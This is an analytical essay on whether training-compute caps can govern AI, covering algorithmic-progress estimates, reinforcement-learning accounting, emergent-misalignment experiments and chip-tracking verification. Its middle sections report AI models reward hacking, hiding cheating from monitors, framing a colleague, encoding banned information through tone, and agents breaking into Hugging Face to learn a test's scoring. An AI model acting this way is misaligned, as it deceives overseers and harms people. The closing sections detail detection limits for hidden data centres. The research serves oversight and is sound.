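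A single test is useful only for a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the test. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula does not include compute, but the capabilities estimated with it rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability.

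Meta's Llama models allow a cleaner comparison, because models in one family share nearly the same methods and differ mainly in scale. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models from 2024 and extended it to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it. The result is similar on the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues. Their average for the Llama families implies that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, and GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4.

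This is good evidence that a developer who enlarges a training run without changing anything else will usually get a more capable model. It is much weaker evidence that, of two models from different years, the one trained with more compute is more capable.

### Models that did more with less

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same measure. The table shows some of the models for which Epoch AI also estimates training compute.

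| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4 but used roughly 1/86 of the training compute. It used less than a third as much as GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5. Epoch calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but only a very large error in them would remove the pattern.

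Each full generation of GPT before GPT-5 had taken about a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have taken a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the size of Aguirre's proposed cap. Instead, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to use reinforcement learning (RL) to make models reason at length, which let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million.

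Epoch warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between tests. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* goes further, claiming that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore produced eighteen months of improvement.

The saving may have been temporary. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large a part of the total to keep growing so quickly. Outsiders can no longer easily check such predictions. Epoch's table lacks compute figures for GPT-5.5 and almost every other closed model released in 2026.

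Developers can also distil a large model (the "teacher") into a small one by training the small one to reproduce the teacher's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also can't produce a model far more capable than the best available teacher. A cap that stopped anyone from training larger models would therefore limit future distillation too, but developers could still distil all the models that already exist.

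Inference compute weakens the link further, since it can make a model more dangerous after training has finished. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks a model can manage by how long they take a human. With the same training compute, GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks when it could use two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks when it could use ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

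The tokens a model generates cost money each time it runs, which might keep the strongest abilities away from people with little money. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that harder tasks often need more steps, but finds that the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly. One study of AI-written software exploits put the cost at about $24 per success. At that price, a limit on training restrains a criminal more than the cost of running the model does.

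### Estimates of algorithmic progress

All of these savings shorten the time a compute cap stays effective. MIRI's treaty uses a figure of 3× a year, which matches the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper on pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher.

Ho and colleagues split a model's capability into a part that comes from compute and a part that comes from everything else:

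C = k × log F + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of adding compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k from twelve Llama models in three families averaged 0.168. Holding k fixed gave a value of b for every model, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

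The result depends heavily on which Llama family k comes from. The original Llama models give 5× a year and Llama 2 gives 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is 1× to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, uses a simpler method. Scher took several capability levels on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them to measure how fast the compute needed was falling. The median line falls 16× a year. A weighted average of the lines, using weights he chose, gives 57×, which he rounds to 60×. His best guess is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

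The evidence behind the headline figures of 6× and 60× differs less than the figures do. The training compute needed to reach one of Scher's capability levels falls about 30,000-fold a year, based on a line fitted to six models. Without that level, his weighted average drops from 57× to about 25×. Ho and colleagues also fitted lines this way and got a median of about 10×, but they put this result in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable. Scher thinks this is unfair because their preferred method uses even fewer models.

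The two estimates also measure different things. Scher wanted to measure how quickly others catch up once someone reaches a given capability level, so he included distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, because they wanted to measure how capability relates to a model's own training run. Scher's figure is more relevant to a government that wants to keep a known hacking ability from spreading. If the government wants to stop anyone from reaching abilities no model has yet, the rate of progress without distillation from a stronger model is more relevant, and that rate is probably slower.

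Some of the apparent progress comes from compute that nobody counted. Scher's compute figures mostly cover pretraining, yet he scored reasoning models at their highest effort, when they use the most inference compute. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers increasingly train for the tests. But the same critic forecast that the compute needed for one level of performance would fall about thirteenfold over the following year, not far from Scher's twentyfold.

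Epoch AI's review of this research gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Its author admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. Even so, 3× now looks too low for a cap that has to deal with both pretraining and post-training.

### How long a cap would last

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes F FLOP today will take F / r^t after t years. The table starts with an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP. The last two columns show when the compute needed would fall to MIRI's cap of 10^24, and when it would fall below 10^22, where MIRI would let anyone train without permission.

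| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until 10^24 is enough | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months | 3 years |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months | 20 months |

At the speed MIRI assumes, sixteen H100 chips would need more than two years for the run in the top row, about seven months at 6× and two days at 60×.

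A cap that stayed at 10^24 FLOP would become weaker every year. After two years of 6× annual efficiency gains, a developer could legally build something as capable as a model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet took. With 60× annual gains, the equivalent would be 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about seven times the compute of Grok 4. This second estimate is almost certainly too high, because Scher's rate describes developers catching up with existing models, and nobody has trained a model that large for them to copy. Under a fixed cap, developers would more likely match the best existing models quickly and then surpass them more slowly.

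Officials could lower the cap to keep up, but they would have to know the rate of progress. If they cut the cap to a third each year and the real rate was 10×, developers at the limit would still have the equivalent of eleven times as much compute after two years. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could give early warning of a sudden acceleration. In simulated data it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. A regulator could use a signal like this to order tests, but not to cut the cap automatically. Lowering the cap would also affect many more universities and small companies, because at 6× a year a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^22 within two years.

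The third option is to slow the improvement, which is why MIRI combines its cap with limits on research. If those limits halved the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, from 6× a year to about 2.4×, the cap would last twice as long. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^24 after two years, compared with 2.8 × 10^23 without the limits.

How well this works depends on where the improvements come from. Epoch's review suggests that most of them may come from better data, including text written by other models, rather than from new algorithms. Inspectors might find it harder to recognise restricted research if it consisted of choosing and writing better training data.

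Some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones, which strengthens the case for a cap. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few such ideas at ever larger scales, then holding compute fixed would also slow that progress. But none of the training runs in these experiments exceeded 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to a cap of 10^24 assumes that the pattern continues across a millionfold increase. Epoch also points out that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

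### Counting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what a compute cap should count. Suppose a company trains a coding model with N parameters and discards nine of every ten attempts. For each token the model learns from, it generates ten, at 2N operations each, or 20N. The update takes another 6N, for a total of 26N. A developer who counted only the updates would report less than a quarter of the computation. If another large model graded the attempts, the total would be higher.

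Counting chips and hours avoids this argument but is less precise. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL, where the model spends much of its time generating text. If an inspector knew only how many chips were used for RL and for how long, their highest estimate of the FLOP would therefore be four times their lowest.

A company could also split the work by training ten copies of a model on different skills, each in its own RL run, and then training one final model to imitate all ten. Every run could stay below the cap unless the law added them together. But adding up all of a company's compute would count too much, because most of it may have little to do with the finished model. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Osogami raises a harder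 case, an agent that keeps learning from its own successes while people are using it and so has no final training run to measure.

These details matter more as RL grows. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that every company was still spending only a small amount on it. Epoch reported in September 2025 that developers might be able to increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, though not for much more than a year. The evidence for 2026 is poor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the software company Cursor disclosed that RL for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the underlying model. The newsletter Signal to Noise puts post-training at 80% of the compute used to train leading models, but gives no source. RL probably now accounts for a large share of training compute at the leading companies,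 but outsiders can't tell how large.

MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training older models partly addresses this. In Epoch's illustration, the new kind of post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining. For Llama 3.1 405B, a tenth would be 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 38 times the treaty's limit, so the limit would rule this out for the largest published models. For a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth is 10^23 FLOP, about where the limit begins. If Epoch's rough factor of ten held at that size, the result could match an older kind of model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP. The limit also doesn't cover extra inference compute, which involves no training.

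### Compute and hacking ability

Almost all of this evidence concerns general ability. Hacking is the dangerous ability with the most public data. Closed companies' models get the best results at it, but others follow quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models with published weights trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

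The published models may also have needed less compute. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noticed that the best of them seemed to take about a tenth as much as the best closed models, but the reply was that this might mostly reflect missing figures for the closed ones. The largest recent jump was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a larger training run caused that jump, because the compute figure for Mythos Preview is missing too.

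Governments could test whether danger rises with training compute. Developers must already notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, and AISI runs hacking tests. Someone with access to both the compute figures and the tests could give every model the same number of tokens during testing, record pretraining and RL compute separately, and see how well each predicts the scores. The comparison should include smaller models and cover only those released within a few months of each other. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a strong correlation across many years could appear even if compute explained little of the difference between models released around the same time.

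A trigger needs only a reasonable correlation between compute and danger, because officials examine each model afterwards. A cap has to meet a stricter standard, set by the most dangerous model it allows rather than the average one. If one model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP could shut down a hospital's network, that would be a serious argument against a cap of 10^24 FLOP, even if a hundred others trained with the same compute were harmless.

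## Does the kind of training matter more than its amount?

People who want to limit end-to-end optimisation think that what developers reward a model for matters at least as much as how much compute they use. In 2023, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much end-to-end optimisation would improve language models. Developers have since tried much of what the two were arguing about.

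### What Christiano and Habryka expected

Habryka expected developers to train agents with much more end-to-end RL on complicated tasks, and thought this would greatly improve performance. He doubted that splitting a task into readable pieces helped much, and pointed out that Auto-GPT, an early agent built this way, didn't work. Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make only a marginal difference, probably smaller than the gain from training on human ratings. He expected models to improve by writing out their reasoning, using tools and breaking up problems, all of which they had learned by copying people.

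Habryka was right about performance. Epoch AI estimates that RL for long reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have, which is more than a marginal gain. Christiano was partly right too, because these models do better largely by writing more reasoning, and he had offered to bet that the gap between a model's instant answers and the answers it reaches by thinking in writing would widen. But he didn't expect RL to contribute much to that.

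He also gave a 50% chance that agents would gain about as much from splitting a problem among separate model calls, each given only its own part. The gains Epoch AI describes came from a model reasoning for longer, not from splitting up problems this way. This is a problem for Christiano's safety argument, which depends on small models exchanging readable messages.

The forecasts about readability are harder to score. Christiano predicted that models trained end to end would keep using reasoning steps that people could at least superficially understand. Habryka expected the written reasoning to become a less faithful account of how a model got its answer. Christiano agreed that this would happen on problems of any fixed difficulty, because better models could solve them without writing anything down.

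Evidence is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning reveals its cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, used RL to train GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with loopholes. The model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. But Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that Olmo 32B could work through a problem honestly in its written reasoning and then submit a cheat.

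### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

The best-known evidence that end-to-end RL makes models more dangerous, not just more capable, came from Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic used RL to train models on coding tasks from its own production systems that a model could pass by cheating. According to Golechha and colleagues, who work at AISI, the models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

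Anthropic had told its models about the cheats, either in the prompt or by first training them on documents that described the cheats. Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so several groups have tried to repeat the result with open models.

The AISI team trained four models on programming problems with three loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them in most runs. The team then measured wider misbehaviour with six tests. In one, the model works for a trading firm and learns that the board will give the AI a larger role if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can invent and report a violation. The table shows results for the two sizes of Olmo. The rows for prompts cover only the runs with the worst misbehaviour.

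| Model | Source of the cheats | Average over six tests | Framed the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B | Training documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 32B | Training documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |

Size doesn't explain much here, because the larger model behaved worse in one version and better in the other. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the four models, showed little extra misbehaviour after learning to cheat from prompts, and never learned to cheat from documents alone. Chance explains a lot, since the 39% and 65% come from two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed.

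A later experiment, reported in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), gave a clearer result. It used RL to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. In five runs, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. Models that never learned to cheat showed no comparable rise, and neither did models that received the same RL after the researchers closed the loopholes.

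In other runs, Jose and Stastny added a few words to the training prompt saying that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. (AISI had tried this method on its own models and found no measurable benefit.)

These runs used the same model, the same RL algorithm and similar amounts of compute. They differed in whether the model could earn reward by cheating and in what the prompt said about cheating, so they are good evidence that the kind of training matters. They give less support for a ban on RL, because the harmless runs used RL too.

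A compute limit would not have caught the harmful runs either. Each run updated the model only 24 times, using four problems per update. Even with a hundred 10,000-token attempts at every problem, generating the attempts and training on them would have taken about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. MIRI's treaty would allow well over a thousand times as much compute for post-training an existing model.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding tasks, without telling them that any loopholes existed. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS replaced the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. But both scored close to zero on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test it had also failed before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider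 misbehaviour by telling the models during training that cheating was terrible and evil, so that they would have to disobey to earn a reward. The models cheated anyway and still didn't misbehave more widely.

Their best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a bad character. They also suggest that describing the cheats in advance, as Anthropic and AISI did, may teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with malice. They admit that their RL may have been too weak. One reader replied that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment with RL had also failed. If so, the published experiments make the effect look more reliable than it is.

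### Misbehaviour without reinforcement learning

The two models that Yudelson and Ivanov couldn't corrupt with RL did become broadly misaligned through imitation. When the researchers repeated an earlier experiment by fine-tuning them on examples of insecure code, both models misbehaved well beyond coding. A law that banned RL but exempted imitation would have prohibited the less harmful training method.

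Ordinary training on documents can have a similar effect. In AISI's experiments, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved more after training on documents about the cheats, before any RL. Jose and Stastny tried to use documents to improve behaviour instead. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find faults, and it came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat through RL, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never been trained on the documents.

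Imitation can also introduce cheating that later RL amplifies. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine numbers to reach a target, but could also edit the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from RL alone. The team then had the other models imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were cheats, and repeated the RL. Several of them then cheated, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, did so on 96% of the problems.

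This is stronger evidence against a rule that lets developers train models to imitate anything than against Cohen's proposal. Many developers train on the output of other models, whereas Cohen wants models to imitate people, and o4-mini is itself a product of RL.

As Christiano argued, developers can cause reward hacking without changing a model's weights, for example by picking the best of many attempts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the same mathematics to describe training a model, selecting among its outputs and repeatedly rewriting its prompt. A bad instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of answers, but an engineer can read the prompt, compare it with earlier versions and undo the change. That is much harder with billions of parameters, which supports Christiano's preference for readable parts, regardless of how the law treats RL.

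### Rewarding approved steps

MONA, Google DeepMind's version of process-based reward, differs from ordinary RL in what the agent learns to maximise. Ordinary RL trains an agent to maximise the total reward over a whole task:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Under MONA, the agent at each step i maximises only:

rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on.

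*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in three experiments, giving both the same feedback. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were very easy to pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

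In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to signal the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. This made its decisions more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality. The model trained with MONA did roughly as well as a model could without that information.

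The third experiment was a simple game in which an agent is supposed to push only one box into a hole while a camera watches. With ordinary RL, the agent blocks the camera and pushes in a second box for extra reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data DeepMind released for one version of this game and confirmed that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath did not independently repeat the training.

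Heath also replaced the game's perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The agent still didn't cheat, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. An imperfect overseer may reduce performance less than this drop suggests, because Heath trained his agent for about 1,500 steps, while DeepMind trained for around a million.

MONA also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on the decisions that followed, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. And MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

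The DeepMind team accepts that MONA may make AI less capable. For example, they say it could miss a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a blunder and only later saw was brilliant. The team thinks MONA could still produce superhuman systems, but doesn't recommend it for today's models, in which developers can usually detect and correct cheating.

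Other work suggests that process-based reward is hard to use well. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers rewarded a video-editing agent for good working habits, such as inspecting the video, as well as for its results. It did worse than an agent trained on results alone on all but one type of task. After the 30th update, its reward for good habits kept rising while its results declined, perhaps because it used too many of its steps for checking and reflecting. When the researchers phased out the extra reward between updates 20 and 30, the agent scored 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 scored by the agent trained on results alone.

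*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a cruder failure, in which a model learned to raise its process reward by repeating the same criticism over and over. Both projects mixed process-based and outcome-based reward, so neither tests MONA directly. They do show that a model can game judgements of its methods as well as of its results. Christiano's guess that process-based RL would be much more competitive than imitation could still be right, but these experiments give developers little commercial reason to prefer it to outcome-based RL.

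### Penalising what a model writes

In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat. When they applied too much of this pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

A model can learn to conceal things without such a penalty. In one run of the loan experiment, the DeepMind team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and hinted at it through tone. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the RL began.

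The AISI team found another possible cause, the penalty that developers often add during RL to keep a model close to its original behaviour. When this penalty was high, Olmo 32B more often cheated without saying so in its reasoning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious real case so far, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The agents should have been isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

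This looks like outcome-driven behaviour, because the agents went to great lengths to learn about a score, in ways their developers hadn't intended. OpenAI paused some of its RL training afterwards, but we can't tell from this incident whether RL was the cause, since there was no comparison with agents trained without it. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, and a model trained only to imitate human hackers might also have looked for a way around the test.

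The attack is even weaker evidence about the effect of model size. The agents ran on advanced models trained with both large-scale pretraining and RL, and nobody has run the same test on a small model with the same RL or a large model without it. It is also possible that RL led the agents to try to learn about the scoring, while their general ability, which depends partly on training compute, let them break in.

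The incident also exposes a limit to Christiano's hopes for readable agents. The agents left a large written record, which helped investigators afterwards, but an engineer can't follow 70,000 messages as they arrive, even if each is in plain English. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

### Comparing equally capable models

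Of the experiments described here, MONA comes closest to the test Christiano named, which is whether process-based RL makes deceptive alignment more likely at a fixed level of capability. Both versions started from the same model and received the same feedback, but they didn't end up equally capable. The MONA model wrote better programs and made less accurate loan decisions. The experiments also measured cheating over several steps, which isn't the same as deceptive alignment, because a model can write easy tests that training rewarded without having a hidden goal.

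A better experiment would take several sizes of one model family and train two copies of each, one on outcomes and the other on an overseer's approval. The researchers would stop training each copy when it reached a chosen score on tasks that leave no room for cheating, then compare how the copies behaved when they appeared to be unobserved. They would need several runs of each because AISI's results varied so much between random seeds. If the copies trained on outcomes misbehaved more at every size, this would support a rule about rewards. If misbehaviour rose mainly with size, it would support a limit on large models.

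The researchers should also record how much compute each copy needed to reach the chosen score. If a small model can't reach that score when trained on approval alone, a developer who wants that level of ability must choose between a larger model and outcome-based reward, both of which Christiano would like to avoid.

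## Can a limit on compute be checked?

A compute cap only works if somebody can tell when a developer has broken it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this job into three tasks: bringing newly made chips under control, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's treaty and Aguirre's plan. The proposals concentrate on the third task, monitoring known chips, and cover the other two less. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the permitted amount of compute falls.

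The analysis covers specialised AI chips but excludes gaming cards and ordinary processors. It is also limited to what is technically possible, so it doesn't cover whether governments would let foreign inspectors in.

### Following new chips out of the factory

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector at these companies' sites can count chips before they are shipped around the world.

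In MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring begins when a factory makes the processor and its memory, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chip is installed in a declared facility. Each country keeps a register of its chip clusters, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and updates it every 90 days. An owner who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips.

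Scher and colleagues propose stricter controls on chip-making equipment than on chips. Treaty members could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. A country could join the treaty, use imported equipment to build up a chip industry and then leave, whereas imported chips would be useful for only a few years.

Much of this could start soon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari rates how ready twenty mechanisms are. He thinks that a chip registry needs engineering work but no new research, and that officials can already use customs data to look for smuggling. He gives a similar rating to a method of checking a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves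 that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But current chips would need new software to take part, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of tracking would be enough to control new chips today. If it failed, governments could halt production, since only a handful of factories make them. The level of the cap makes little difference to tracking, because inspectors follow each chip individually. But a low cap makes small losses more serious, since a thief needs fewer chips to exceed it. If the cap were very low, a secret factory might eventually make chips good enough to exceed it, though nobody can build such a factory covertly now.

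The industry may not stay concentrated. China has its own growing supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, so a treaty would need inspectors there as well as in Taiwan. Ansari estimates that governments could lose much of their leverage over chip makers by about 2032 in the pessimistic case, or about 2036 in the optimistic one.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Factory inspections don't cover chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch located the sites that house about 3 million of them (15%) and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million or so to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work could trace most of this last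 group, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so the 15% is a poor guide to what a government could do. Officials could require every owner to report, read the sales records of chip makers and server companies, and question the technicians who build data centres. Smuggled chips would be harder to trace this way. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

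A list of owners also doesn't show which building the chips are in. Satellite images can help, mainly by showing cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), all of which becomes heat, so it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. These are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

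The 10 MW figure comes from a single project by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four misses are not much evidence about where the detection limit lies, and intelligence agencies may do better than a researcher with public images. But Scher and colleagues reach a similar estimate. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

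Electricity records have much the same limit. Unlike most shops and offices, AI data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate, day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity as these smaller ones.

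All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could run secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The best evidence might then come from people who worked on the site. A large data centre needs builders, cooling engineers, suppliers and researchers, and any of them could talk. Smaller sites need fewer people, so this method also works less well on them.

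### How long a hidden site would need

How much these gaps matter depends on how quickly a site of a given size could break the cap:

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If each chip achieves 40% of that peak (its utilisation), 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table repeats this calculation for other cluster sizes. Its last column shows how soon after the treaty takes effect Scher and colleagues would want all clusters of each size registered.

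| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 50 years | Year 2 |

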